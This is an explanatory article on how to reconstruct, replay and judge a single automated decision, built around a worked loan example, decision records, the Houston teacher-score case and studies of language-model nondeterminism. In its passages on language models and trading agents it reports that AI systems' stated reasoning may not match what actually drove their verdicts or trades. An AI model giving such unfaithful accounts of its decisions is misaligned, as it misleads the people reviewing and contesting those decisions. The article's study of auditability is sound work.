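# Explaining a single decision by a deployed machine-learning system, and testing whether it would repeat

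## What it takes to account for one automated decision

An automated decision is an outcome that a computer system assigns to one case, such as a refused loan, a flagged insurance claim or a closed complaint. Many of these systems use machine learning, which means that a program derived their rules from many past cases rather than a person writing them out. Accounting for a decision means establishing how the system reached it, whether the system would reach it again, and whether the outcome should stand. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists all study this problem, usually under the heading of "explanation", a word that covers several questions with different answers.

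Mara, a fictional applicant, asks a lender for a loan. The lender's model takes three facts about her: her yearly income in thousands, her debt-to-income ratio (the share of her income that goes to repaying debts, in percent) and the number of payments she has missed. It computes

score = 40 + 0.5 × income − 0.6 × debt-to-income − 8 × missed payments

and the lender approves anyone who scores 30 or more. Mara has an income of 32, a debt-to-income ratio of 40 and one missed payment. Her score is 40 + 16 − 24 − 8 = 24, six points short, and the lender refuses her. The refusal is the decision, 24 is the score, and 30 is the cut-off, the value a score must reach for a favourable outcome.

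### Training, scores and cut-offs

The lender wants to know whether Mara will repay. Nobody can observe that in advance, so the lender predicts it from things it can observe. Training turns old cases into a prediction rule. The lender collects records of past loans, each with the borrower's three inputs and whether the borrower repaid. A program then searches for the numbers (here 40, 0.5, 0.6 and 8, which practitioners call parameters) that best separate the people who repaid from those who did not. Finally, the lender tests the finished model on loans left out of the search, because a model can fit its training cases closely and still do badly on new ones.

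The lender, not the model, sets the cut-off. A low one lets in more borrowers who will default, and a high one turns away more who would have repaid. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) calls this an ethical choice that the decision-maker has to make. With a cut-off of 24, the same model and the same inputs would have given Mara her loan. It is therefore imprecise to say that the model refused her, because the model produced a number and the lender's rule turned it into a refusal. In government, a score may feed an automatic rule of this kind or merely advise an official (Pamuk, *Beyond Transparency*), and an account of the decision has to establish which.

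Anyone can check Mara's formula by hand. Ten extra points of debt-to-income lower every applicant's score by exactly six points. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reserve the term "interpretable" for models like this one, whose designers made the logic explicit and small enough for a person to follow. Other models add up the results of hundreds of branching rules, or pass the inputs through many layers of arithmetic in a neural network. In these models the effect of ten extra points depends on the rest of the application, so they might lower one person's score by two points, lower another's by nine, and leave a third's unchanged. Even a lender that owns such a model and prints out all of its thousands or millions of parameters can't tell from them why Mara scored 24. Secrecy can add to the difficulty. Analysts therefore explain complex models after the fact, for instance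 by changing the inputs and seeing how the score changes. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but no one has found a way to make a language model interpretable by design.

### The questions that one refusal raises

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), a Harvard working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists listed three questions people want an explanation of a decision to answer: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the outcome, and why two similar cases came out differently. The list needs to be a little longer for a deployed system.

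- What happened? Which inputs, model version and cut-off applied, and what did people do with the result?
- Which inputs mattered, and how much?
- What change to the inputs would have reversed the decision?
- Would the same case end the same way again? The test may be a re-run (the same input through the same model), a refit (the model trained again with another random seed, data sample or permitted design choice) or a trial with irrelevant details altered.
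- Was the decision right?

Mara's case shows how much the answers can differ. Debt lowered her score by 24 points and the missed payment lowered it by 8, so a letter naming debt as the main factor would be accurate, but it would be a poor guide to what would have changed the outcome. Without the missed payment, Mara would have scored 32 and got the loan, whereas her debt ratio would have had to fall by a quarter, from 40 to 30, just to bring her score up to the cut-off of 30. Income added 16 points, so it appears on no list of factors that counted against her, yet an income of 44 would also have brought her score up to the cut-off. The ranking of debt above the missed payment also depends on whom Mara is compared with. The 24 points compare her with someone who has no debt, and if she were compared with an applicant who has an ordinary amount of debt, the missed payment may well rank first.

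These figures also describe the lender's model, not the world, a distinction that *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) emphasizes. The weight on debt reflects old loans, in which borrowers with heavier debts tended to repay less reliably. The formula does not show whether Mara would become a safer borrower by paying down her debt.

If the lender re-runs Mara's application, she scores 24 every time. This shows that the software is consistent, but not that the model is the only reasonable one. Suppose the lender refits the model on a different sample of past loans, and the weights come out at 0.6 for income and 0.5 for debt, with the rest as before. Mara now scores 40 + 19.2 − 20 − 8 = 31.2, and the lender approves her. If both versions predict repayment equally well over all applicants, the refusal depended partly on which sample the lender happened to draw. Lenders routinely refit their models.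 Upstart's *2025 Annual Report* describes a lending model that the company updates throughout the year and trains on more than 100 million repayment events, so which version scores an applicant can depend on the month they apply.

Mara's formula has no input for the spelling of her street or the tone of her covering letter, so changing either cannot change her score. There is no such guarantee for a system that reads the letter. Someone also has to decide which details should be irrelevant, which is a judgement about lending rather than a measurement.

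None of this settles whether the refusal was right. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions that "right" might refer to. The actual decision is the one the lender made using the data it held and the model it trained. The epistemically correct decision is the one the lender's own cut-off would give if the data were true and the estimated probability of repayment were accurate. The normatively correct decision depends only on whether Mara would have repaid, which is what the lender was trying to predict.

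Suppose the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same surname. Mara's true score under the lender's formula is then 32, so the refusal is wrong by the lender's own rule, even though the log accurately records what the model received and every re-run returns 24. Or suppose the data are true and the model's estimates are sound, but Mara would have paid every instalment. The refusal is then epistemically correct but normatively incorrect, and probably no one will find out, because without the loan Mara has no chance to repay it.

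What Mara should ask for depends on whether she wants a better decision in future or the past one revoked. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) calls the first aim recourse and the second contesting. For recourse, it helps her to learn that a debt ratio of 30 would be enough. For contesting, that fact is close to useless, but proof that the missed payment was not hers could be enough. The paper treats justifying the use of the model as a whole as a separate task, which falls to developers and lenders, not to Mara. That justification depends on the model's track record across all applicants, and a model that is right about nine in ten of them may still be wrong about her.

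Pamuk makes a related distinction between a causal explanation and a justification. "The formula gives 24" explains the refusal. To justify it, the lender has to defend the result, including the choice of an eight-point penalty for a missed payment, by some standard outside the model.

In practice, explanations often merge these questions or leave some out. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, took 25 real statements of reasons from 25 online platforms, which European law requires to explain why they restrict content or accounts. In 18 of the statements, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule the platform cited. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding under Brandes's supervision, but the pattern of telling recipients what happened and not why the rule applied is familiar. Research has a similar gap. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to survey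 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 77% proposed a new method while 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they questioned, nearly a quarter had never checked whether their explanations reflected the model or had assumed that they did.

### The kinds of system that now decide cases

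Mara's lender uses classical machine learning, the oldest of the designs now in service. In a global survey for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 75% of financial firms reported adopting classical machine learning, 71% generative AI and 52% agents, though more than half of the firms with agents were still piloting them. About 54% were at least piloting AI for credit risk. The designs differ in the evidence they leave for anyone who later has to account for a decision.

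A tabular scoring model, such as the one in Mara's case, takes a row of figures and returns a score. Such models handle a great deal of lending automatically. Upstart says more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, with no human intervention on its side. The evidence for a decision is just the row of inputs, the model version, the score and the cut-off. If the lender kept all four along with the model itself, an investigator can redo the calculation. The model does not produce reasons for the score, so someone has to work them out from the formula or, with a complex model, by experiment.

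A language model, the technology behind chatbots, generates text one fragment at a time, each depending on what came before. A lender can give it Mara's whole file and ask for a verdict with reasons. Those reasons are also model output, and they are faithful only if they reflect what actually produced the verdict. A page of prose that gives sensible weight to her debts and missed payment may look like the richest evidence, but it could accompany a refusal caused by something else in the file. The software also usually picks each fragment partly at random, so a second run may produce different reasons or a different verdict. An investigator needs the exact instructions, the documents supplied and the settings as well as the answer.

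Decision models are the newest kind. The company TypeSafe released the first, Jev, in September 2026, and its founder presented it as a model for software to call, not for people to chat with (Almeida, 2026, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*). *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) defines a decision model as one that receives a text or other data, a question, and a list of possible answers written by the caller, then scores each answer and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. It does this in a single pass, without writing any reasoning, so the entire result might be "yes, 0.97". Other developers followed quickly, and by November *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) had compared 14 such models. It reports that repeated calls to five of them mostly returned the same verdict.

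A decision model states no reasons, reliable or not, and its probability is not a substitute for them. Brom and Weigang point out that, if the model is well calibrated, 0.97 is how often answers given with that confidence are right across many cases, and does not describe any single answer. They also found that one typing error can overturn a decision with a probability of 0.9999.

Part of the explanation lies outside the model. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, part of the company's documentation, advises developers to ask several narrow questions and combine the answers in their own code. In a refund example that AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) recounts, Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, while ordinary code checks eligibility and applies the limit. An investigator who has the probabilities but not the code cannot reconstruct the decision to refuse a refund. The same page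 describes a higher-stakes use, in which a recruitment firm, Jack & Jill, has Jev score 6,000 candidates for each open role and passes the top 2,000 to a second model, so 4,000 people per role get no closer review.

The distinction between language models and other decision systems is already becoming less clear. Single-pass answers do badly on problems that take several steps, such as date arithmetic or chained rules. *ThinkJev* (2026) describes a system that answers easy questions at once but writes out its reasoning before answering hard ones. Such a system could leave only a set of probabilities as evidence for one applicant's decision and a written text for another's.

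Agents take many steps before they decide. An agent handling Mara's application might fetch her credit file, search her bank statements, query an employer's records and then recommend a refusal, with a language model choosing each step based on the last. The log can run to hundreds of entries, and the step that determined the outcome may come early, such as opening the wrong customer's file. Repeating the run is harder than repeating a decision made from a fixed row of figures, because the sources the agent consulted may have changed. Brandes also relies on work by Zhao and colleagues, who showed that a log written only by the audited party cannot prove that it is complete, even if no one has altered any of its entries.

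## Reconstructing the decision from its records

Anyone who wants to re-run Mara's application or dispute the refusal first needs to know exactly what the lender's system did with it. The evidence is in the decision record, which is whatever the lender stored at the time about the inputs, versions, settings, output and human steps. The lender can rarely fill a gap in the record later, because developers replace models, credit bureaus update their files and staff forget.

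### What an investigator needs

The investigator needs the input as the model received it, which for Mara is the numbers 32, 40 and 1. Her application form is not enough, because other software processes it before the model receives its input. Nobody can recalculate the 24 without those three numbers.

That other software preprocesses the data by converting units, calculating ratios and filling in blanks. Mara's debt-to-income ratio, for example, is her yearly repayments of 12,800 divided by her income of 32,000. Filling in blanks is riskier because the model's input doesn't show which values were filled in. If the credit bureau had sent nothing about missed payments and the software had filled the gap with a 1, the input would look just as it does now. To tell a real missed payment from a filled-in one, an investigator needs the raw data, the version of the preprocessing code and a mark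 wherever the code supplied a value.

The sources and dates of the data matter for a similar reason. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes tracking the data that leads to a decision, the decision itself and its later effects, along with the organizations involved at each point. It observes that people usually lose sight of data once it moves from one company or software system to another, so one faulty sensor can cause disruption far away without anyone seeing the connection. The report of Mara's missed payment might have passed from a phone company to a credit bureau to the lender. If the record holds only "missed payments: 1", nobody can tell which of the three made a mistake, who has to correct it or which other lenders received it. Without dates, nobody can tell whether the lender used an old copy of a file that the bureau had already corrected.

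"Exact model version" means a stored copy of the model, or at least a fingerprint (a short code computed from the model file, which changes if the file does). A product name isn't enough. The refit described earlier would have given Mara 31.2 and a loan, so without the exact version an investigator may be testing a model that never scored her. Firms that rent a language model from a vendor have less control over the version. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents built on language models, points out that vendors update hosted models without notice, so the version a firm validated may not be the one it is running.

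With a language model, the record also needs the prompt (the instructions and text supplied to the model) and any documents that the software retrieved and added. Without these, an investigator can't tell whether the model didn't use a fact about Mara or never received it. Execution settings (the hardware, number format, batching and software used for the arithmetic) make no practical difference to a sum as small as Mara's, but they can change the output of a large neural network. If a re-run gives a different result and the settings are unknown, an investigator can't tell whether the model changed or only the settings did.

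The record needs both the score and the cut-off. If the lender had stored only "refused", no one could tell that Mara was six points short, or whether the lender applied the right cut-off. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives an example from fraud detection. A payment scores 0.72, passes because only scores of 0.75 or more go to review, and turns out to be fraudulent. The investigator then has to ask whether the model scored the payment badly or the threshold was wrong for that type of payment. Solozobov adds that evidence tends to go missing at this point, because separate systems log the score and the rules in different formats and keep them for different periods.

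Business rules that run after the score can override it. Suppose the lender also refuses anyone who has lived at their address for less than six months. Without the missed payment Mara would score 32, but she still wouldn't get the loan if she had just moved house. An investigator who doesn't know which rules ran and what their results were can't safely say what would have changed the outcome.

The last item is a record of which people saw the case, what their screens displayed, whether they changed anything and why. Without it, nobody can tell whether a person or the software made the decision. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, insist that this part of the record capture what actually happened, because daily practice tends to differ from written procedure. For example, a rule that loan officers must check every refusal is not evidence that one of them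 checked Mara's.

### A sufficient record for Mara

Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is true and if someone with no other information, apart from whatever the record refers to, could use it to explain the outcome, bound it (know what people may rely on it for), re-derive it and challenge it. A sufficient record of Mara's refusal might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Application for a personal loan, refused on 3 March 2026 at 10:42 because the score was below the cut-off |
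| Raw data and sources | Income of 32,000 a year, from payslips received on 1 March; repayments of 12,800 a year and one missed payment, from a credit bureau report of 2 March, which the bureau matched to Mara by surname and postcode |
| Preprocessing | Code version 5.1; ratio = 12,800 ÷ 32,000 = 40%; no blanks filled |
| Model input | Income 32, debt-to-income ratio 40, missed payments 1 |
| Model | Loan model 3.2, with file fingerprint, stored copy and test results |
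| Prompt and retrieved documents | None; no language model took part |
| Execution settings | Scoring software 2.4 on a standard processor, double-precision arithmetic |
| Score and cut-off | 24 against 30; the credit committee set the cut-off on 10 January, minutes attached |
| Later rules | Identity and age checks ran; neither changed the outcome |
| Human action | None; the software issued the refusal and sent the letter |
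| Limits | Applies to this application only; not a finding that Mara would default |
| Challenge | Mara may dispute the data or ask a loan officer to reconsider within 90 days |

If the missed payment really belongs to another customer with Mara's surname, the words "by surname and postcode" would lead an investigator to the mistake.

### Replaying a decision and judging it

An investigator can replay the decision with five rows of the table: the model input, the model, the execution settings, the score and cut-off, and the later rules. Putting 32, 40 and 1 through the stored model gives 24 and confirms the refusal. Solozobov argues that many logging systems record only about this much, which is enough to reproduce a decision but not to judge whether the process was appropriate. That judgment depends on whether the right data were available, whether the model was fit for its purpose and whether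 the case met the conditions for a human override. For example, the replay would confirm the refusal even if the missed payment belonged to somebody else. Solozobov analyzed system designs and did not study working organizations, but the distinction between reproducing a decision and judging the process holds for any system whose inputs can be wrong.

A decision can also be open to review without being repeatable. If a loan officer had weighed a letter from Mara's employer, nobody could repeat that judgement exactly. Brandes accepts a record of such a decision as sufficient if it includes a plain statement that the decision can't be re-derived, and of why. The reader then knows to examine the officer's reasons instead of looking for a calculation.

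Cobbe and colleagues extend the idea from the single decision to the whole system. They use the term "reviewability" for keeping technical and organizational records that let someone later assess both an individual decision and the process behind it. They divide the process into four stages: commissioning, model building, decision-making, and investigation. For Mara's lender, the commissioning records would include its reasons for wanting a model and the risks it considered. The model-building records would cover which old loans it used for training and which designs it tried and dropped. The decision-making records would cover most of what is in the table, plus what followed from the refusal, and the investigation records would cover audits and what the lender disclosed to outsiders.

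The approach comes from English administrative law, where courts mainly review whether an official followed a proper process, rather than whether the outcome was right. A proper process includes considering all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant or factually false. A reviewer can check much of this by looking at which inputs a model's designers chose and what data went in for the case, without understanding the inside of the model, so the approach is practical for opaque models. But a lender could pass such a review and still have refused someone who would have repaid.

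Cobbe and colleagues warn that indiscriminate logging takes vast storage, endangers the privacy of the people in the records and leaves reviewers with too much to sift through. They want records that are accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to whoever is owed an account. But if only one part of a process is documented, a fault may seem to lie there when it began somewhere else.

A record can also look complete and be false. Brandes made 164 faulty variants of three invented records, each with a single defect, and ran a standard format check on them. The check caught every variant that lacked a required field and none of the others, and it accepted a record whose rule, limits and route of challenge were empty. Better checks can catch more of these defects, but a false record in the correct format passes all of them. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and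 colleagues, in which some described coworkers who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them, once the records were used to hold people accountable.

It also matters when an explanation was written, because a reader can't tell an honest explanation written months later from a rationalization. As Brandes recounts, the US Supreme Court held in 2020 that an agency defending a decision may elaborate on the reasons it gave at the time but may not add new ones. The rule doesn't bind private lenders such as Mara's, but an investigator has the same grounds for giving less weight to reasons the lender produces only after she complains.

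### The Houston teachers

In the 2011–12 school year, the Houston, Texas, school district began rating its teachers partly with a score that neither they nor the district could check. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas described the method in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). The software company SAS compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardized tests with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. In most years, student performance made up half of a teacher's overall appraisal. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and about a fifth to a quarter of those teachers left in each of the first three years.

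The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers (Education Week, 2017). SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district. The district admitted that it did not verify or audit the scores or pay anyone else to do so. It also conceded that teachers could not replicate a score with the information available to them. The teachers' expert could not replicate one either, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher could get. If someone found a mistake in a score, the district would not promptly correct it.

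In May 2017 the judge refused to dismiss the claim that the district had denied teachers due process, Courthouse News reported. The ruling let the claim go ahead, but the case never reached a final verdict. Ravitch (2017), in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*, reprinted the union's announcement of a settlement that October, under which the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers cannot independently test or challenge them.

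For the due process claim, the judge counted a score as "accurate" if SAS had calculated it correctly by its own method, from the right test results and with properly working software. The judge treated whether the score measured good teaching as a separate question, so the claim that went forward concerned only whether a replay would produce the same scores. Even if SAS had opened its code and every score had come out the same, the teachers could still have argued that student test results are a poor guide to who teaches well.

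### What trading agents record, and what European law will require

Houston's investigators lacked access to a calculation. With agents, the necessary records may never have existed. Ren and colleagues set a simple test for trading agents: whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone. They list five elements that this takes:

- time-stamped inputs
- the agent's reasoning
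- a link from each order to the intent behind it
- the model version and configuration
- any human intervention

None of the studies in the survey records all five items, and the closest record three. Two of these, a live trading contest called Alpha Arena and a tracking platform called NextFund, keep inputs, reasoning and order links but not the other two items. The survey covers published research, not the private systems of trading firms. A single coder classified the studies, often from summaries, so the exact pattern is provisional. Reasoning text and time-stamped inputs are the most common items. Reasoning is easy to store, but Ren and colleagues treat it as a claim to test, because agents' explanations often fail to match what drove their trades.

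They use an invented case to show why the gaps matter. An agent receives an altered headline about an upgrade to a company's stock and stores the belief that the company's outlook is good. It buys shares two days later and again two days after that, giving the upgrade as its reason, and then loses money. A reviewer who has only the orders and the stated reason sees two sensible purchases. If the system had linked each order to the stored belief, and the belief to the headline, the reviewer could trace the loss back to the false headline and identify both purchases that relied on it, while leaving an unrelated bond trade alone.

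The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to Ren and colleagues. The logs must be kept for at least six months, though financial institutions keep them under the documentation rules that already govern them. High-risk uses include credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so these duties would cover a European lender like Mara's. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them, and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from a Slovenian regulator, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. An event log also contains less than a full record of a decision, and Ren and colleagues find it unsettled whether firms must keep an agent's prompts, retrieved documents and reasoning.

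### Whether the model or a person settled the case

Houston's school district denied ever dismissing teachers solely because of low scores. The judge concluded otherwise, partly from letters telling teachers that the board had accepted their dismissal for reasons such as "insufficient academic growth as reflected by value-added scores". More often the record contains only an officer's name and a click on "approve", and Solozobov concedes that a log alone can't show whether the officer reviewed the recommendation or approved it as a formality. Patterns over many cases help, because an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is probably not reviewing them.

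Experiments can measure the influence of a score more directly. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports one run during the 2022 admissions round of a selective US university. The researchers trained two models to predict admission, one on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores, on a scale of one to ten, to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, without knowing which. If the officers followed the scores, applicants should have done better when the officers saw the higher of their two scores.

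Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score instead of the lower raised the chance of admission by an average of 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, which is compatible with no effect. So there is no clear sign that arbitrary differences between the models affected the officers' decisions. The data rule out an average effect much above one percentage point. But because only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, a one-point increase would still mean a quarter more admissions.

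The effect did not grow steadily with the size of the models' disagreement either. Where the first model's score was three points higher, 5.3% of applicants were admitted when officers saw the higher score and 1.6% when they saw the lower. (The paper prints this difference with a minus sign, but its admission rates show that it is positive.) Where the scores were five points apart, applicants were admitted less often when officers saw the higher score. This looks more like noise in small groups than a rule that officers followed.

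Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the officers ignored the score or took it seriously but discounted modest differences. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, but they would have done so even if no officer had looked at it, because the models predicted admission from much of the same material the officers read. The setting also favoured independent judgement, since the officers were experienced, had essays and recommendation letters to read, and were given the score as a rough guide to where to direct attention. These conditions are very different from those of a loan officer who has a hundred more files waiting and a screen that displays "refuse".

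Other research that Lee and colleagues review gives mixed results. Sele and Chugunova found in 2024 that people overseeing automated recommendations were less likely to intervene on the least accurate ones, which oversight is supposed to catch. Stevenson and Doleac found that higher risk scores led judges in Virginia to impose longer sentences, although the judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores and used the scores less over time. By contrast, a randomized trial by Imai and colleagues found that giving judges a pretrial risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that child-welfare screeners followed a displayed score less often when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

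The claim that "a human made the final decision" therefore needs evidence from each setting, and neither the admissions result nor the Virginia result can substitute for that evidence. Even a good experiment gives only an average, and the officer in a particular case may have been an exception. A lender that wants evidence about a single applicant could have officers record a provisional decision before they see the score. If an officer had marked Mara's file "approve" and changed it to "refuse" after seeing the score of 24, the record would be strong evidence that the score settled her case.

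## Running the same case again on the same model

If the decision record holds the input, the model version and the settings, an investigator can re-run the case. Mara's formula gives 24 every time, but a language model given her whole file may produce a different verdict on a re-run, even if the file and the model's parameters are unchanged. The source of that variation determines how many re-runs the investigator needs and under what conditions.

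### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

The most familiar source of variation between runs is the random choice of each token (a word or part of a word), which *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains. The model gives a raw score to every token in a fixed vocabulary, the software turns those scores into probabilities, and a pseudo-random number generator draws one token. If "refuse" has a probability of 0.7 and "approve" 0.3, about three runs in ten will approve. When the model writes out its reasoning first, one different word early on can lead to a different verdict.

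A setting called temperature controls how random the output is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. An operator can also fix the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, so that every run uses the same random draws. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a fixed seed reproduces a run only if the model, its input and the arithmetic are also the same.

Outputs can vary even at temperature zero because computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. A summary on OpenAI's developer forum of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the computer rounds the first sum. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A large neural network performs an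 enormous number of additions.

The order of addition changes from run to run mainly because of other users. According to the Thinking Machines post, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the load on the server varies, and with it the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. The post offers this in place of a common explanation, that the many processors inside a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large models, finish in an unpredictable order. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism. GPU software splits a long sum into pieces, adds up each piece and combines the results, and it chooses the split to suit the batch size. Other people's data never enter Mara's calculation, but their requests can affect the order in which the GPU adds up hers.

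The effect on long texts can be large. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's page about the same post, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again among other traffic. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens but had almost nothing in common after the first mismatch. Rounding has many more chances to change a long chain of reasoning than a one-word verdict.

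Operators also save time and memory by using number formats with fewer digits. Standard 32-bit numbers (FP32) carry about seven significant decimal digits. TF32, a faster format for multiplication, keeps about three, BF16 keeps between two and three, and 8-bit formats (FP8) keep roughly one. With the same settings, a model using a coarser format may still give the same answer every time, because the format itself doesn't add randomness. But a lender that changes the format between the original decision and the re-run may get a different answer from the one the applicant received.

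The last source of variation is a change to the model under the same name. Vendors update hosted models without notice, as Ren and colleagues warned, and researchers often can't avoid the problem either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, used undated names to request their language models, so the same request sent today might reach a different version. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, review research reporting that an outsider can sometimes compare the outputs of repeated requests to detect that a provider has substituted a cheaper or less precise version.

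### When an arithmetic error can flip a decision

Let s be the score that exact arithmetic would give, t the cut-off and e the arithmetic error. The system approves if s + e is at least t. An applicant who should be refused gets a loan only if e is positive and at least as large as t − s. An applicant who should be approved loses the loan only if e is negative and larger in size than s − t. A flip in either direction therefore requires

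|s − t| ≤ |e|

which is the condition that Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, derive. The distance from the score to the cut-off must be no larger than the error.

Mara's score is six points below the cut-off, and rounding errors in her sum are far too small to reverse her refusal. An applicant with the same debt ratio and missed payment but an income of 43,999.20 would score 40 + 21.9996 − 24 − 8 = 29.9996, which is only 0.0004 short. An upward error of 0.001 would raise that score to 30.0006 and get the applicant the loan, while a downward error of the same size would leave the refusal in place. Ordinary arithmetic makes much smaller errors in such a short formula, but coarse number formats can make larger ones. BF16 stores an income of 43.9992 thousand as 44, and that change alone would bring the score to exactly 30.

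For a language model that answers with one of two words, the difference between the two words' raw scores serves as the score. The condition doesn't apply when the answer is sampled at random, because sampling has no cut-off. If the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.97, it will still approve in about 3% of runs, even if the arithmetic is exact.

### The same model under different arithmetic

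Zhang and Chu measured how often differences in arithmetic change decisions by varying the execution settings while keeping the models, cases and cut-offs fixed. The 204,204 cases came from four public datasets, covering incomes and employment in a Californian census survey, Californian mortgage applications, and hospital stays of diabetes patients, some of whom were readmitted within 30 days. They tested three kinds of tabular model and two language models, with 4 billion and 24 billion parameters. Each language model read a case as text, and its raw scores for two possible answers determined the decision.

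The settings fall into two tiers. Tier 1 keeps every stored parameter the same and changes only how the processor multiplies and adds, so any flip must come from the arithmetic. Tier 2 covers shortcuts that companies commonly use in deployed systems, such as BF16 and FP8. These can also round the parameters or involve different software, so a flip in tier 2 can't be attributed to arithmetic alone. The table compares the 4B model's decisions on H100 GPUs with its decisions under 64-bit arithmetic.

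| Settings | Tier | Decisions changed, of 204,204 | Computing cost per million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict FP32 | 1 | 0 | $42.49 |
| TF32 | 1 | 41 | $9.81 |
| BF16, standard software | 2 | 586 | $5.63 |
| BF16, vLLM serving software | 2 | 448 | $12.93 |
| FP8, vLLM serving software | 2 | 3,654 | $12.40 |

Strict 32-bit arithmetic changed no decisions on two other GPUs either. TF32 changed 39 decisions on a second GPU, against 41 on the H100, but the overlap that Zhang and Chu report implies that only about 22 cases flipped on both, so who was affected depended on the hardware and its software. All the cases TF32 flipped were close to the cut-off. FP8 changed 1,789 of 69,370 mortgage decisions (2.6%), including some much further from the cut-off. Among the tabular models, logistic regression (the type closest to Mara's formula) and decision trees never changed a decision in tier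 1.

The 24B model's results changed the most. On 20,000 employment records, it selected 45% of people under strict 32-bit arithmetic and 54%, over 1,900 more people, when vLLM served it in FP8 with the same cut-off. The FP8 version also passed a test of the gap between men's and women's selection rates that the strict version had failed. But when Zhang and Chu adjusted the cut-off so that both versions selected the same number of people, the FP8 version failed too, so its earlier pass doesn't show that FP8 is fairer.

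Adjusting the cut-off restores the number of people selected, but the people themselves may differ. In the hospital data, even if each version of the 4B model had flagged exactly its own top 10% of stays, the FP8 version would have added 232 stays and dropped 232 others.

These errors can also tend in one direction. The default setting on an Apple chip cuts off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value. This flipped 31 of a small neural network's employment decisions, all in the same direction, and 27 of those decisions were about men. Zhang and Chu present this as an illustration of the mechanism, since the numbers are too small to establish a disparity.

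The exact rates won't apply to other systems. The 4B model was barely better than chance at predicting readmission, and it selected fewer than one in a thousand people in the employment data, so its cut-offs were unusual. The 24B model's result is easier to interpret because its employment cut-off was near the real employment rate. No company or hospital acted on any of these decisions.

The 24B model under FP8 returned exactly the same scores on every run, which may be the most important detail for someone investigating a single case. Re-running the case would have shown no variation, and only a comparison with other settings would have revealed that the decision depended on the number format. In BF16 under vLLM, the same model's results did vary between runs. Two runs agreed on every decision, but a third changed four of them.

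### Repeat tests of judges and decision models

Many repeat tests of language models concern "judges", models that grade other models' answers. A judge reads a text and returns a verdict, much as a claims or loan system does. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, released in 2024 and 2025, choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same question.

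That average includes about three in ten questions that never flipped and 28% that had a flip rate above 20%. The figures are probably higher because Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality and shuffled their order between trials. Some of the flips may therefore come from the order and not from re-running. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the flips but did not eliminate them.

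Temperature also made a large difference in other tests. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero but as little as 70% at temperature one. In essay grading, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributes 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated scores to temperature, depending on the model.

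Decision models, which don't sample words, are steadier than models that do. Subramanian sent 50 requests twice to each of five hosted models. Four made the same choice every time, and the fifth, d1-ultra, did so in 96% of the 47 pairs that completed. The probabilities were less stable, moving by up to 0.07 for Jev and 0.11 for d1-ultra. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) found that Jev kept the same top answer in 96.8% to 100% of identical repeats.

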